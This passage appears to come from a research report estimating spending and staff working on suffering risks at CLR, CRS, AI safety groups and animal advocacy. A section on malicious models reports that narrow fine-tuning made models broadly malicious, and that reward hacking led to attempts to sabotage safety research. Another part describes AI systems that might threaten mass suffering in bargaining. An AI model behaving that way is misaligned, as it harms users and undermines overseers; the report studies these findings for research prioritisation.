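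CLR's trustees seem to have made a similar adjustment. They put three months of operating expenses at about £452,000 "based on spending in 2024", which is £1.81m a year, less than the £2.36m total. They don't explain the difference, but subtracting depreciation, dilapidations and grants from the total gives £1.82m. The trustees had good reason to keep the rent, since they wanted to know how much cash CLR might need, but there is good reason to remove most of it when estimating research effort.

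Excluding rent, depreciation and dilapidations also changes the trend. CLR's remaining spending was £1.44m in its first accounts, £1.28m in 2023 and £1.36m in 2024, so the cost of premises accounts for all of the apparent growth. If grants to other people are also excluded, spending falls each period, from £1.43m to £1.24m and then £1.22m.

The spending figures also depend on when we count the cost of fitting out the old office. The accounts spread it over three periods, but CLR had paid nearly all of it by the end of 2022. If we count purchases of fixed assets when CLR made them, and leave out depreciation, losses on disposals and the unpaid bill for dilapidations, the three figures become £2.24m, £1.73m and £1.96m. On this measure, CLR spent the most in the first period.

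The lower figure is a better guide to what more resources would add, because CLR has already left the expensive office and its next donors will mostly be paying for something else. The office money should count in full if the aim is to measure how much donors have given up for the sake of s-risks, since they could have given it to something else. It should also count in full if the next £100,000 were likely to be spent the same way, with £42,000 going on premises.

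The total excludes the cost of premises but includes other costs besides salaries. "Everything else" includes £77,299 for travel and accommodation, £67,801 for software and £38,959 for contractors, all of which could easily have supported research. It also includes £27,327 for immigration costs and £44,434 for lawyers, auditors and accountants, which belong in the total because any organisation of this kind has to pay for them.

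### CLR's spending after 2024

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has to file its 2025 accounts by the end of October 2026. It filed the last three sets on 30 or 31 October, and in April 2026 the newest accounts on the Charity Commission's register were still those for 2024. CLR also publishes yearly budgets, including one for 2025, but the accounts will be a better guide to what it spent.

The 2024 figure is a poor guide to 2026, because CLR now has nine staff and a much cheaper office. Adding up the remaining costs can give a rough estimate.

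CLR's average staff cost per person was £73,800 in 2023 and £50,400 in 2024. The reason for the difference is unclear, so the two figures can serve as upper and lower limits. Nine people would then cost between £454,000 and £664,000, with a midpoint of £559,000.

Other running costs, excluding premises and grants, came to about £305,000 in 2023 and £363,000 in 2024. If they shrink in proportion to the staff, they will be around £200,000 in 2026. But they may not shrink, because CLR wants to do more research that needs a lot of computing power, and audit fees don't fall in proportion to staff. The high estimate therefore keeps them at £363,000.

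Adding £57,600 for the office gives a central estimate of about £820,000 for CLR's own work in 2026, with a range of £700,000 to £1.08m. New accounts could easily show these figures are wrong by 20%, but the estimates are still likely to be closer to the true amount than £2.36m is.

### Spending at CRS

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) spends far less. It publishes short financial reports instead of audited accounts. Its *2021 Year in Review and Our Plans for 2022* gives spending of £81,477 for 2021, including four paid internships. Spending rose to £101,866 in 2022, and CRS reported £110,760 for 2023.

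Salaries made up 96% of CRS's spending in 2021 and 2022, and 90% in 2023. CRS lists no rent. Its biggest cost after salaries in 2023 was £7,163 for paid work tests (trial tasks for job applicants). So CRS's accounts don't need the kind of adjustment that CLR's do.

The reports contain small errors. The 2023 report gives total available funds as £172,454.89, which is the 2022 figure, but the opening balance and donations for 2023 add up to £171,520.50. The opening balance is also £1,618 lower than the amount CRS said it had carried forward from 2022. Neither error affects the spending figures, since the separate costs add up to the stated total in all three reports.

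A more serious source of error is that the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) published two spending figures for 2023. *Year in Review 2023* (2023) gives £75,555, but this covers spending only up to October and is 32% below the full-year figure. Scaling it up from ten months to twelve gives about £91,000, which is still £20,000 too low. CRS published its 2024 report on 19 October 2024, so the same caution applies to any spending figure in it.

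For recent years, it is safer to use the Center for Reducing Suffering's (CRS) own summary. In late 2025, CRS said its yearly budget had historically been around $125,000 and that it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. The $125,000 figure fits the reports for 2021 to 2023, which average £98,000 a year, or about $125,000 at $1.28 to the pound.

CRS's spending understates its effort. A budget of $200,000 for about five FTE allows at most $40,000 each, even if CRS has no other expenses. At the same exchange rate, CLR's average staff cost was about $64,500 in 2024 and $94,500 in 2023. If CRS has four FTE, as seems likely, employing them at CLR's rates would cost between $260,000 and $380,000. The staff are in effect donating the difference of $60,000 to $180,000.

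No accounts record that donation, and adding it to spending would be confusing, but it matters when comparing the two organisations. In 2026, CRS is about a fifth of the size of CLR by spending but closer to half by FTE.

### Who pays for the work

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) says it relies entirely on individual donors, whom it calls "a diverse group of individuals". But its financial reports give only a single total for donations, so they don't show whether one or two people provide most of the money.

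The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) depends mainly on institutional donors. It names Macroscopic Ventures (a Swiss non-profit), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland, but doesn't list amounts beside their names.

According to the accounts, CLR received £2.27m in grants and donations in 2024, of which £2.09m came as grants. In 2023 almost all of it did. These figures probably overstate the role of institutions, because people who wanted to support CLR could give through EAF, and their money might then reach CLR as a grant from a charity.

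The Center on Long-Term Risk also has to disclose how much it received from related parties, which are people or organisations with close ties to a charity or its trustees. It received £2.73m from them in its first accounting period, £1.63m in 2023 and £471,584 in 2024. The 2024 amount included £9,002 for its grant fund. Related parties' share of its total income fell from 81% to 54% and then to 20%.

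The accounts don't name the related parties, so they don't show whether CLR found many new supporters. Macroscopic and EAF are the obvious candidates for related parties, since the trustees describe CLR as affiliated with both. A funder can stop being a related party but keep giving, for example if the person who connects it to the charity leaves the board. CLR's chair resigned in July 2023. Some of the fall in related-party donations may therefore come from existing funders no longer being classed as related parties.

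Even so, CLR has depended heavily on a few sources. Without money from related parties, its income in the first period would have been about £644,000, little more than a third of its spending. In 2023 it would have been £1.41m, or 70% of its spending.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned a "significantly smaller" budget for 2023 than in 2022 because of a funding shortfall. Total spending still rose because CLR spent more on its office, but spending on everything else fell by 11%. By the end of the year, however, its income had exceeded its spending by £1.04m.

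An estimate for a field like this should therefore include a date. If CLR lost one large funder, dedicated spending could fall by a third or more once its reserves ran out, and one new funder could double it. A field of the same size with 500 small donors would be much more stable. Because a few decisions could account for most of the money, the total is also a poor measure of how many people have looked at s-risks and thought them worth funding.

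### Counting grants once

Suppose a foundation gives £50,000 to a charity, which passes it to a researcher, who spends it on a year's rent and food. Each of the three can truthfully report £50,000 spent on s-risks. Adding their reports gives £150,000, although the money paid for only one year of research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) both receives and makes grants, so an estimator can count the same money more than once. Donors who want to support outside researchers can give to the CLR Fund, which CLR keeps separate from its other money. In 2024 CLR received £136,949 for the fund and paid out £137,486 in grants, which are already included in its total spending of £2.36m. An estimator who added the fund's grants and the grantees' spending to that total would count the £137,486 three times.

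The solution is to count the money only once. One can either leave the grants in CLR's total and ignore the grantees' spending, or subtract the grants and count the grantees' spending separately. The second method is better here because it separates the cost of CLR's own staff from the cost of people who work elsewhere.

The accounts of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also leave out grants that CLR recommended but EAF paid. In 2023 CLR paid £31,533 from its fund and £2,471 in scholarships, and it recommended four grants worth £63,900 that EAF paid. Its accounts therefore show only about a third of the £97,904 that it paid or recommended that year. In 2024 EAF paid another £9,724 on CLR's advice.

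A small discrepancy in the 2024 figures also remains unexplained. The trustees describe three grants from the fund totalling £128,874, which is £8,612 less than the figure in the notes to the accounts. The grants that EAF paid can't explain the gap, because they came to a different amount. The higher figure seems the better choice, because it is the one the auditors' opinion covers.

A grant from a funder in one field to an organization in another can also be counted twice. The Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) supported research by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on whether certain kinds of training make AI models spiteful, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). If CLR received and spent that money, it belongs in the total for dedicated work. An estimator who then adds a share of CAIF's budget as related work would first have to subtract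 its grant to CLR. Grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund need the same adjustment, since both funders could also appear in a list of AI safety funders.

Some grants are hard to assign to either field. For example, a 2023 grant from the CLR Fund paid for an academic to teach less and spend more time on cooperative AI. CLR made the grant because it thought this would help with s-risks, but the academic may have had other reasons for doing the research. The grant counts as dedicated spending if we classify money by its stated purpose, but the rest of the academic's salary doesn't.

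### Funding gaps

In late 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 more for 2026 to expand its team, pay for computing and maintain its target of 12 months of reserves. The Center for Reducing Suffering also sought more money for 2026, and said its funding gap was $150,000 or more.

The two appeals add up to at least $550,000, but not all of this would be extra spending in 2026, since CLR said that part of its appeal was for reserves. CRS already had $75,000, so a budget of exactly $200,000 would have left a gap of $125,000. The gap it reported was larger, and it said that closing it would provide 12 months of funding, which suggests that it was planning for about $225,000 a year.

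Adding the funding gaps to the budgets would count the same money twice. If CRS raises $150,000 and spends it on salaries in 2026, that money is already part of its $200,000 budget.

A funding gap also depends on how ambitious an organisation is. At the end of 2023, the Center for Reducing Suffering was trying to raise $100,000 and expected a budget similar to its previous one. Two years later it wanted 50% more because it had decided to grow, not because s-risks had become that much more neglected. An organisation with no plans to hire could have no funding gap even if it were the only one working on its problem.

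### Dedicated spending in dollars

Most of the amounts above are in pounds, but the two appeals and CRS's recent budgets are in dollars. The table below converts pounds to dollars at $1.28 per pound, roughly the average rate for 2024. Using a single rate keeps exchange-rate changes from looking like changes in the amount of work. A rate of $1.22 or $1.34 would change the converted amounts by about 5%, much less than the other uncertainties.

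The figure for CLR's own work excludes grants and the costs of the old office, but includes £57,600 a year for an ordinary office. Grants for 2023 and 2024 include those that EAF paid on CLR's advice. For 2026, the low and high figures for grants are the amounts CLR itself paid out in 2023 and 2024, and the central figure is halfway between them. CRS's figure for 2024 is its own rough historical average. Its range for 2026 runs from that average to the $225,000 implied by its appeal.

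The last group is the least certain because no accounts cover it. It combines CLR's affiliates with the independent and hard-to-find workers in the head count, totaling five FTE with a range of zero to 14. The table prices each FTE at CLR's average staff cost for 2024. Some of these people may be unpaid, so the estimate is closer to the value of their time than to actual spending.

| Thousands of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2026, low | 2026, central | 2026, high |
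|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLR's own work | 1,665 | 1,635 | 900 | 1,045 | 1,390 |
| Grants made or recommended by CLR | 125 | 190 | 45 | 110 | 175 |
| CRS | 140 | 125 | 125 | 200 | 225 |
| Subtotal | 1,930 | 1,950 | 1,070 | 1,355 | 1,790 |
| People outside both organisations | – | – | 0 | 325 | 905 |
| Total dedicated spending | – | – | 1,070 | 1,680 | 2,695 |

The central estimate for 2026 is therefore about $1.7m, with a range of $1.1m to $2.7m. For the 20 FTE in the head count, that is $84,000 each, which is believable for a mixture of London salaries, part-time writers and overheads. The spending estimates for CLR and for people outside both organisations start from staff numbers, so the two counts aren't independent, and their agreement shows only that they are roughly consistent.

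Adding CLR's latest published total to CRS's budget for 2026 would overstate spending on s-risks, because almost $1.3m of the resulting sum of about $3.2m is the cost of CLR's premises in 2024. That sum is nearly twice the central estimate and makes s-risks look 0.6 points less neglected on 80,000 Hours' scale.

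## How much AI safety work also reduces suffering risks

AI safety is the largest field whose work might also reduce s-risks. It is so much larger than the s-risk field that even a tiny overlap weight matters. At a weight of 0.02, every 1,000 AI safety workers add as much to the weighted total as all 20 FTE of dedicated s-risk work.

### How many people work on AI safety

For years, the usual estimate was that about 400 people worked on AI safety. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 100 in governance and other non-technical work. 80,000 Hours also put the total at about 400 in January 2023. Both estimates are long out of date. In the comments on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese said the true number could be much higher because he suspected that academic work had grown faster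 than the new organisations.

His replacement, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives about 1,100 FTE in September 2025, 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. McAleese looked for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. He found 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones.

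McAleese's count is too high in some places and too low in others. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. The non-technical list counts 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another commenter, an academic, argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and so left out researchers at universities and companies who do the same work without calling it AI safety, probably including many in China. McAleese largely agreed.

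His individual figures may be inaccurate. For example, he puts CLR at 5 FTE, although it now has nine staff. Adding his AI safety total to a count of dedicated work on suffering risks would also count those 5 FTE twice unless they are subtracted first.

The count is now a year old. McAleese found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. If that rate continued, there would be 750 by late 2026, and with slower growth in non-technical staff, the field would have about 1,300 FTE in total. But funding has grown much faster than 21%, and the original count was probably too low. A reasonable central guess for late 2026 is 1,700 FTE (1,000 technical and 700 non-technical), with a range of 1,300 to 2,500.

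Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of effort as AI agents do more of the research. A team of ten that runs hundreds of agents still counts as ten people. This affects AI safety more than the s-risk field, because much of CRS's work is writing and philosophy. Agents could still speed up CLR's experiments on language models, though.

### How much money the field receives

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders and what each expects to give. Its rows add up to about $566m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. The 2025 figures are mostly records of past grants, while the 2026 figures mix grants already made with targets and best guesses.

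More than half of the money in both years comes from Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track for over $1bn in 2026. Manifund gives a higher figure for 2025, $409m, because it counts everything in two of Coefficient's funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks.

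The totals are too high in some ways. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and makes its own grants, so some money is counted twice. Manifund also counts everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned only 86% of it to AI. Many commitments also cover several years. Coefficient is paying Redwood Research more than $70m over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68m over three. But the totals cover only philanthropic funders, so they leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

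The estimated overlap therefore depends heavily on whether we measure money or headcount. Dividing $566m by 1,100 FTE gives about $515,000 per FTE, six times the $84,000 for dedicated s-risk work. Applying a weight of 0.02 to headcount adds 22 FTE from AI safety, roughly doubling the dedicated total. Applying the same weight to money adds $11m, almost seven times the spending on dedicated work. Headcount seems the safer basis, because a multi-year commitment of money for computing power is a poor measure of how much work people are doing now. The weights below apply to headcount.

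The new money also seems to go mostly to work with little connection to s-risks. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160m for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250m in 2026, focuses its AI resilience programme on biological and cyber threats, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. By contrast, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and two other funders offered up to $10m, about half a per cent of the $1.85bn, in a joint call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. If this pattern holds, the average AI safety worker's work is becoming less relevant to s-risks as the field grows.

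### Which AI safety work is relevant

80,000 Hours considers some AI safety work directly relevant to s-risks. This includes cooperative AI and efforts to ensure that mistakes in a system's design or operation don't lead to extremely bad outcomes. 80,000 Hours doesn't say what share of the field this work makes up.

McAleese's categories suggest that the share is small. His technical list has only two entries under multi-agent alignment, totalling 11 FTE, and one organisation, with 2 FTE, that studies the risk of locking in bad outcomes. Together they make up 2% of his technical total. The 2% is a lower limit, since researchers in his broad "LLM safety" (large language model safety) category might well do relevant work.

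We can divide AI safety work into four areas: cooperation and conflict between AI systems, malicious or spiteful behaviour, general alignment, and misuse and governance. Work in each area could reduce s-risks in a different way.

### Cooperation and conflict between AI systems

Suppose two powerful AI systems act for rival states or companies and have incompatible goals. One threatens to cause mass suffering unless the other gives way. If the other refuses, perhaps because it doubts the threat or has already committed never to yield, the first may carry out the threat.

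Research could interrupt this sequence at several points. It could help AI systems credibly show each other their goals and what they will do, or keep them from rushing into commitments they can't take back. It could also give a system a surrogate goal, a harmless goal added to its real ones, so that anyone who wants to threaten the system will target that goal instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk was already evaluating surrogate goals and ways to prevent races to make commitments in 2022.

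Any of this work could fail because nobody uses it. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk was still drafting the policies on safe Pareto improvements that it wanted to propose to AI companies, and it had found cases where promoting such agreements might undermine them. The research could also prove irrelevant, because most experiments use today's language models in simple games, and systems that bargain over whole planets may behave differently. Sufficiently capable systems may also work out how to avoid disastrous conflict without help.

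### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a British charity that funds and promotes research on cooperative AI, is the hardest organisation to classify. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025) describes the charity's two purposes as advancing education and research and protecting the public. CAIF's stated vision includes avoiding "the worst cooperation failures involving AI", but the report does not mention suffering on an astronomical scale.

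CAIF spent £1,731,887 in 2024, down from £2,345,257 in 2023. Of this, £1,028,238 went on grants. The largest were £276,001 to the University of Michigan, £233,416 to the University of Washington and £169,401 to Harvard, and a further £278,142 paid for PhD fellowships. CAIF spent £381,545 on staff (six on average) and £249,931 on events, including a summer school for 46 people and a retreat for 38 senior researchers. It also ran a contest in which 197 people submitted language model agents to cooperate in text-based worlds similar to tabletop role-playing games. Like most research in this area, the contest is only distantly related to preventing a war between superintelligent systems.

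Almost all of CAIF's income comes from a single funder, Macroscopic Ventures, which promised $11.4m over four years. The $3.0m for 2024 is worth about £2.34m at $1.28 to the pound, compared with a total income of £2.37m. Ruairí Donnelly, one of Macroscopic's founders and a former chair of CLR, sat on CAIF's board until June 2025. Jesse Clifton, CLR's former executive director, joined the board on the day Donnelly left. But the trustees in 2024 also included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, neither of whom is known for working on s-risks.

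Judged by its stated purpose, CAIF is related work, so it adds nothing to the dedicated count. Its connections to the s-risk field could be a reason to count it as dedicated: its main funder and some of its trustees have close ties to the field, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says it helped build cooperative AI as a field. These connections are good evidence about why some people support CAIF, but weaker evidence about how its grantees use the money.

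If work is counted by type of activity, all of CAIF's spending counts, because 80,000 Hours names cooperative AI as relevant to s-risks. CAIF spent $2.2m in 2024 (at $1.28 to the pound), more than the central estimate of $1.7m for all dedicated work in 2026. Including it would raise the spending total to $3.9m and make s-risks look 0.7 points less neglected on 80,000 Hours' scale.

CAIF counts in part if work is weighted by its expected effect on suffering risks. Its six staff, eight fully funded PhD fellows and grants to universities probably amount to about 20 FTE, some of it in later years. At a weight of 0.3, that equals six workers dedicated to suffering risks. McAleese's lists don't include CAIF, so an AI safety total taken from them would leave out the organisation with the strongest case for a high weight.

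### Malicious and spiteful models

An AI system could also cause s-risks because it wants others to suffer or to lose. A malicious system might hurt people as an end in itself. A spiteful one would accept some loss to make someone else worse off, which would make it dangerous in any negotiation. Ordinary training could produce such a system by accident.

The best evidence that this can happen is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it broadly malicious. In the original experiment, researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions about other things, about a fifth of its answers contained malicious advice, praise for tyrants or claims that AI should enslave humanity. The unmodified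 GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. The broad malice mostly disappeared, so the code can't be the whole cause. Plausibly, the model learned a malicious character along with the code, because secretly sabotaging a user's program fits such a character. CLR calls such characters personas.

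The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) collaborated on the original paper. It also lists a paper that found the same thing can happen when the training examples show reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A further case study found that it can happen even when the training data contains no misaligned behaviour. CLR also studied whether reinforcement learning on zero-sum games makes models spiteful, but it hadn't published this work by the end of 2025.

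In follow-up work, OpenAI's researchers examined the internal activity of affected models and found a pattern that they linked to a "toxic persona". A small amount of further training on good examples largely reversed the effect. Anthropic found that reward hacking in realistic training could lead to wider misalignment, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) led work on one remedy, called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as telling the model to write insecure code. Because the instruction explains why the model should write such code, training is less likely to change the model's general character. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. According to CLR, Anthropic found that the technique works against reward hacking and the emergent misalignment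 that results from it.

These experiments are far removed from an s-risk. A model that gives malicious answers a fifth of the time is inconsistent and may have no lasting goal of harming anyone. Systems that could cause astronomical suffering may be trained very differently. Inoculation prompting also requires developers to know which bad behaviour to expect. A future system might be malicious enough to kill people without trying to keep them alive to suffer.

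### Whether laboratory work should count

OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on malicious personas may reduce s-risks even though that isn't its stated purpose. A training method that prevents malice does so whatever its inventor's motives, and the companies are far better placed than CLR to put one into practice. It would be strange to give full credit to a CLR paper on inoculation prompting but none to Anthropic for applying the technique to a widely used model.

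There is still a reason to give the laboratory employee a lower weight on average. A company has a strong incentive to study malice that shows up in normal use, but much less incentive to study spite that might appear only when two very powerful systems bargain. CLR chooses its projects for their relevance to s-risks, so its unpublished work on spite is the kind a company might never do. Some laboratory projects may still deserve a weight of 1.

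Malicious personas are less neglected than s-risks as a whole if work at AI labs counts. McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff and OpenAI has 15, and both figures are probably too low. If a quarter of those 55 people spent a few months of the year on malicious personas, they would do about as much work as CLR's four-person empirical team does in a year.

### General alignment

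Most technical AI safety work is meant to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, or to detect when they don't. It includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities and methods for supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. This work could reduce s-risks because people who control their AI systems can stop them from causing suffering, and most people would want to.

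Most obviously, alignment could fail to reduce suffering risks if the people in control are cruel or don't care about the minds their systems create, because an aligned system would carry out their wishes efficiently. Two rival governments could also each have a perfectly obedient AI and still end up in a catastrophic conflict.

Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni discuss that second problem in a 2022 series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The answer affects the overlap weight because alignment work deserves more credit if it would prevent such conflicts anyway.

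How much AI safety work reduces suffering risks differs across three cases. In the first, AI systems are aligned and wise enough to avoid conflicts that nobody wants. Alignment research then accounts for most of the reduction in risk, and specialized work on conflict adds little. In the second, the systems are aligned, but they or their overseers make a bad commitment before anyone understands the consequences. Alignment doesn't prevent this, but the "overseer's manual" that the Center on Long-Term Risk was working on in 2022 might. In the third, alignment has failed, but developers may still be able to influence some broad features of the resulting system, such as whether it has a preference for conflict.

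Alignment research makes the third case rarer but helps little once it happens. So the weight given to alignment should depend on how much of the risk from conflict lies in each case. It should be fairly high for someone who expects aligned systems to avoid conflict and thinks most s-risks come from misaligned ones, and low for someone who worries mainly about hasty commitments by obedient systems. CLR's researchers have an incentive to find their own speciality important, but the second case doesn't seem far-fetched, since people with loyal and competent advisers have started many wars.

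Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 article that defined s-risks, argues that alignment researchers with an interest in strategy may be especially well placed to reduce these risks. His reason is that the most promising measures depend on how advanced AI systems work and how developers train them, which the s-risk community has historically known less about. He thinks such researchers might notice when a useful measure becomes possible.

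Gloor's claim suggests that hundreds of people already have the right skills, but it does not by itself support a high overlap weight. Gloor is talking about what these people could do if they gave s-risks some of their attention, while an overlap weight measures how much their work on something else already reduces s-risks.

Gloor doesn't think general alignment work makes s-risk work unnecessary. He points out that even someone who expects alignment to fail can try to influence how it fails. He also expects the net effect of general alignment work on s-risks, whether good or bad, to be smaller than that of the most targeted measures. Both points are reasons to set the weight well below 1.

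### Misuse and governance

Work on misuse tries to keep people from doing harm with AI, and governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that constrain how people build and use it. Either could reduce s-risks by keeping powerful AI away from someone who would use it to torture or oppress others. 80,000 Hours mentions a possible totalitarian dictatorship that lasts forever and perhaps spreads into space. International agreements might also prevent arms races in which threats between AI systems become more likely.

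However, most of the work has more immediate aims. Much of the effort against misuse goes into preventing biological and cyber attacks, which could kill enormous numbers of people but wouldn't normally create suffering that lasts for centuries. McAleese's count of 489 non-technical FTE includes 50 at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study the effects of AI on society today. Even a treaty designed to prevent an AI takeover might not restrict how a dictator uses AI.

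Some funders support more relevant work. Manifund lists power concentration and international agreements among the interests of the GTR AI Safety Fund, which plans to give €50m over three to seven years. Macroscopic's interests include both cooperation between AI systems and misuse prevention. But a policy researcher who accepts such a grant may spend most of it on problems unrelated to extreme suffering.

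### Overlap weights

A group's weight is the share of its work that bears on s-risks, multiplied by how useful that work is compared with dedicated s-risk work. Estimating the two factors separately makes it easier to see where someone disagrees.

| Kind of work | FTE in late 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooperation and conflict between AI systems | 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
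| Malicious or spiteful behaviour | 50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| General alignment | 900 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Misuse and governance | 700 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The 40 FTE for cooperation and conflict consist of McAleese's 11, CAIF's 20 or so and an allowance for people elsewhere. About three-quarters of their work probably concerns interactions that could go badly wrong, and 0.4 seems fair for its usefulness, since little of it deals with threats or extreme outcomes. Multiplying the two gives the central weight of 0.3. The high weight of 0.6 would suit someone who thinks any progress on cooperation carries over to the worst cases, and the low weight would suit someone who thinks research on today's language models will be obsolete before it matters.

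There is no count of the people who work on malicious behaviour, so the 50 FTE is little more than a guess based on the size of the companies' safety teams. The weight of 0.2 assumes that half of their work could apply to powerful future systems and that this half is 0.4 times as useful as dedicated work. The weight is lower than the one for cooperation because companies have commercial reasons to focus on harm that their customers can see. But they also control the training of the most capable models, so the high figure is 0.5.

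The central weight for general alignment is 0.01, based on 5% of the work being relevant and that part being 0.2 times as useful as dedicated work. The high weight is 0.05, based on 20% being relevant and 0.25 times as useful, and might suit someone who thinks aligned systems would avoid most conflicts by themselves. A much higher weight is hard to defend. At 0.2, 900 alignment researchers would be equivalent to 180 dedicated ones, and general alignment would do about nine times as much to reduce s-risks as all the dedicated work. This is conceivable, but alignment would have to prevent most s-risks as a side effect, and the cases of cruel owners and rival governments suggest that it wouldn't.

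The low weight for both of the larger groups is zero, which assumes that their good and bad effects on s-risks roughly cancel out. For misuse and governance, the central weight assumes that a tenth of the work is relevant, and that the relevant work is a tenth as useful as dedicated work. The high weight is 0.03, lower than for general alignment, because so many of the 700 people work on present-day regulation. Anyone who could count the people working on dictatorship or arms races separately should give them a much higher weight, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2, and give most of the others zero.

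## How much work on animals, AI sentience and peace also reduces suffering risks

Animal advocacy, research on whether AI systems can suffer, and work on war and peace might reduce s-risks as a side effect, as AI safety might. Each field needs its own overlap weight, because the fields differ greatly in size and in how their work could affect the distant future.

### The size of animal advocacy

The best recent figures for farmed animals come from Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024*. The 211 organisations that answered its survey, in 50 countries, spent $259.6m a year, about 30% more than the total for 2021. If spending kept growing at that rate, roughly 9% a year, it would be about $310m in 2026. It should soon be possible to check this estimate, because new results are due by the end of the year, according to Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2026* (2026).

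The total is probably too low. Faunalytics' *Mapping Global Animal Advocacy Spending*, which summarises the same data, warns that the survey relied on English and may have been easier for groups in North America and Europe to join. A separate survey of 17 British groups implies a similar total, but may not be independent evidence for it. Faunalytics' *Farmed Animal Advocacy In The U.K* reports that these groups spend £13.1m a year, about 6.5% of the global figure, which would put that figure at $258m at $1.28 to the pound. This is so close to the total that the 6.5% may come from Stray Dog Institute's own total.

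Neither summary gives the total number of staff. Dividing $310m by $84,000, the average cost of one FTE of dedicated s-risk work, gives about 3,700 FTE. Some of the money pays for advertising and animal care, so 3,500 FTE is a reasonable central guess, with a range of 2,500 to 6,000. Most of these people must work for a few big charities, because Faunalytics reports that 65% of the groups have fewer than ten full-time staff and that the largest 8% account for 63% of the spending.

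Stray Dog Institute asked only about animals that people farm or catch for food, so research on the suffering of wild animals has to be added separately. Farmed insects were included, but work on them received less than $350,000, enough for about four people. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes, expected to spend about $1.6m on animal welfare in 2025, including work on farmed fish, shrimp, insects and wild animals (Davis, 2025). An allowance of 50 FTE for all research on wild animals and invertebrates is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to matter much.

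### Whether concern for animals spreads and lasts

The case for counting animal advocates rests on moral circle expansion, and four things have to happen for their work to reduce suffering risks this way. A campaign has to make people care more about chickens, not just change what they buy. That concern has to spread to beings much less like us, such as insects or digital minds. It then has to last until somebody can create such beings in vast numbers, and whoever is in charge then has to act on it. If each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen.

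History offers some support. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people have gradually extended moral concern to more and more beings. But DiGiovanni notes that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion around 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Attitudes to animals can evidently improve while their treatment gets worse. The best-known successes, such as the abolition of slavery, also involved people who could speak and organise for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds might not be able to do.

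One recent sign that concern for animals can reach AI policy is that the code of practice for the EU's AI law now includes risks to non-human welfare among the types of risk that developers should consider. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, staff of Anima International, an animal advocacy group, and people at Sentient Futures, which works on both animals and AI, had recommended this. It's hard to know whether the wording would have been different without them. Still, a few advocates giving evidence to officials is a more direct way to get digital minds considered in policy than waiting for the public to extend its concern for animals to AI.

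Whether such concern would last is even less certain. DiGiovanni suggests that people may keep ignoring wild animals because they don't feel responsible for suffering they didn't cause. Alternatively, people may discount suffering mainly when they can't prevent it, in which case concern would grow as technology improved. If so, much of the change might happen without today's advocates, who would deserve less credit for it.

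More concern for animals or digital minds could also do harm. People who come to see these beings as valuable may want to create more of them, and some could have miserable lives. DiGiovanni also describes a possible near miss, in which developers train an AI system to care about certain beings but get a detail wrong. A system that cares about digital minds but has a flawed idea of happiness might fill the universe with minds in a terrible state, whereas an indifferent system would have no particular reason to make them suffer. Both the harm and the benefit of more concern are speculative.

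### Cage-free campaigns and research on insects

Farmed-animal groups spent over $26m on persuading companies to improve animal welfare, more than on any other activity. Typically, a group asks a supermarket or restaurant chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens and embarrasses it if it refuses. These campaigns are a good way to help hens now because they can succeed without anyone at the company changing their mind about hens. For the same reason, they are a weak way to change values over centuries.

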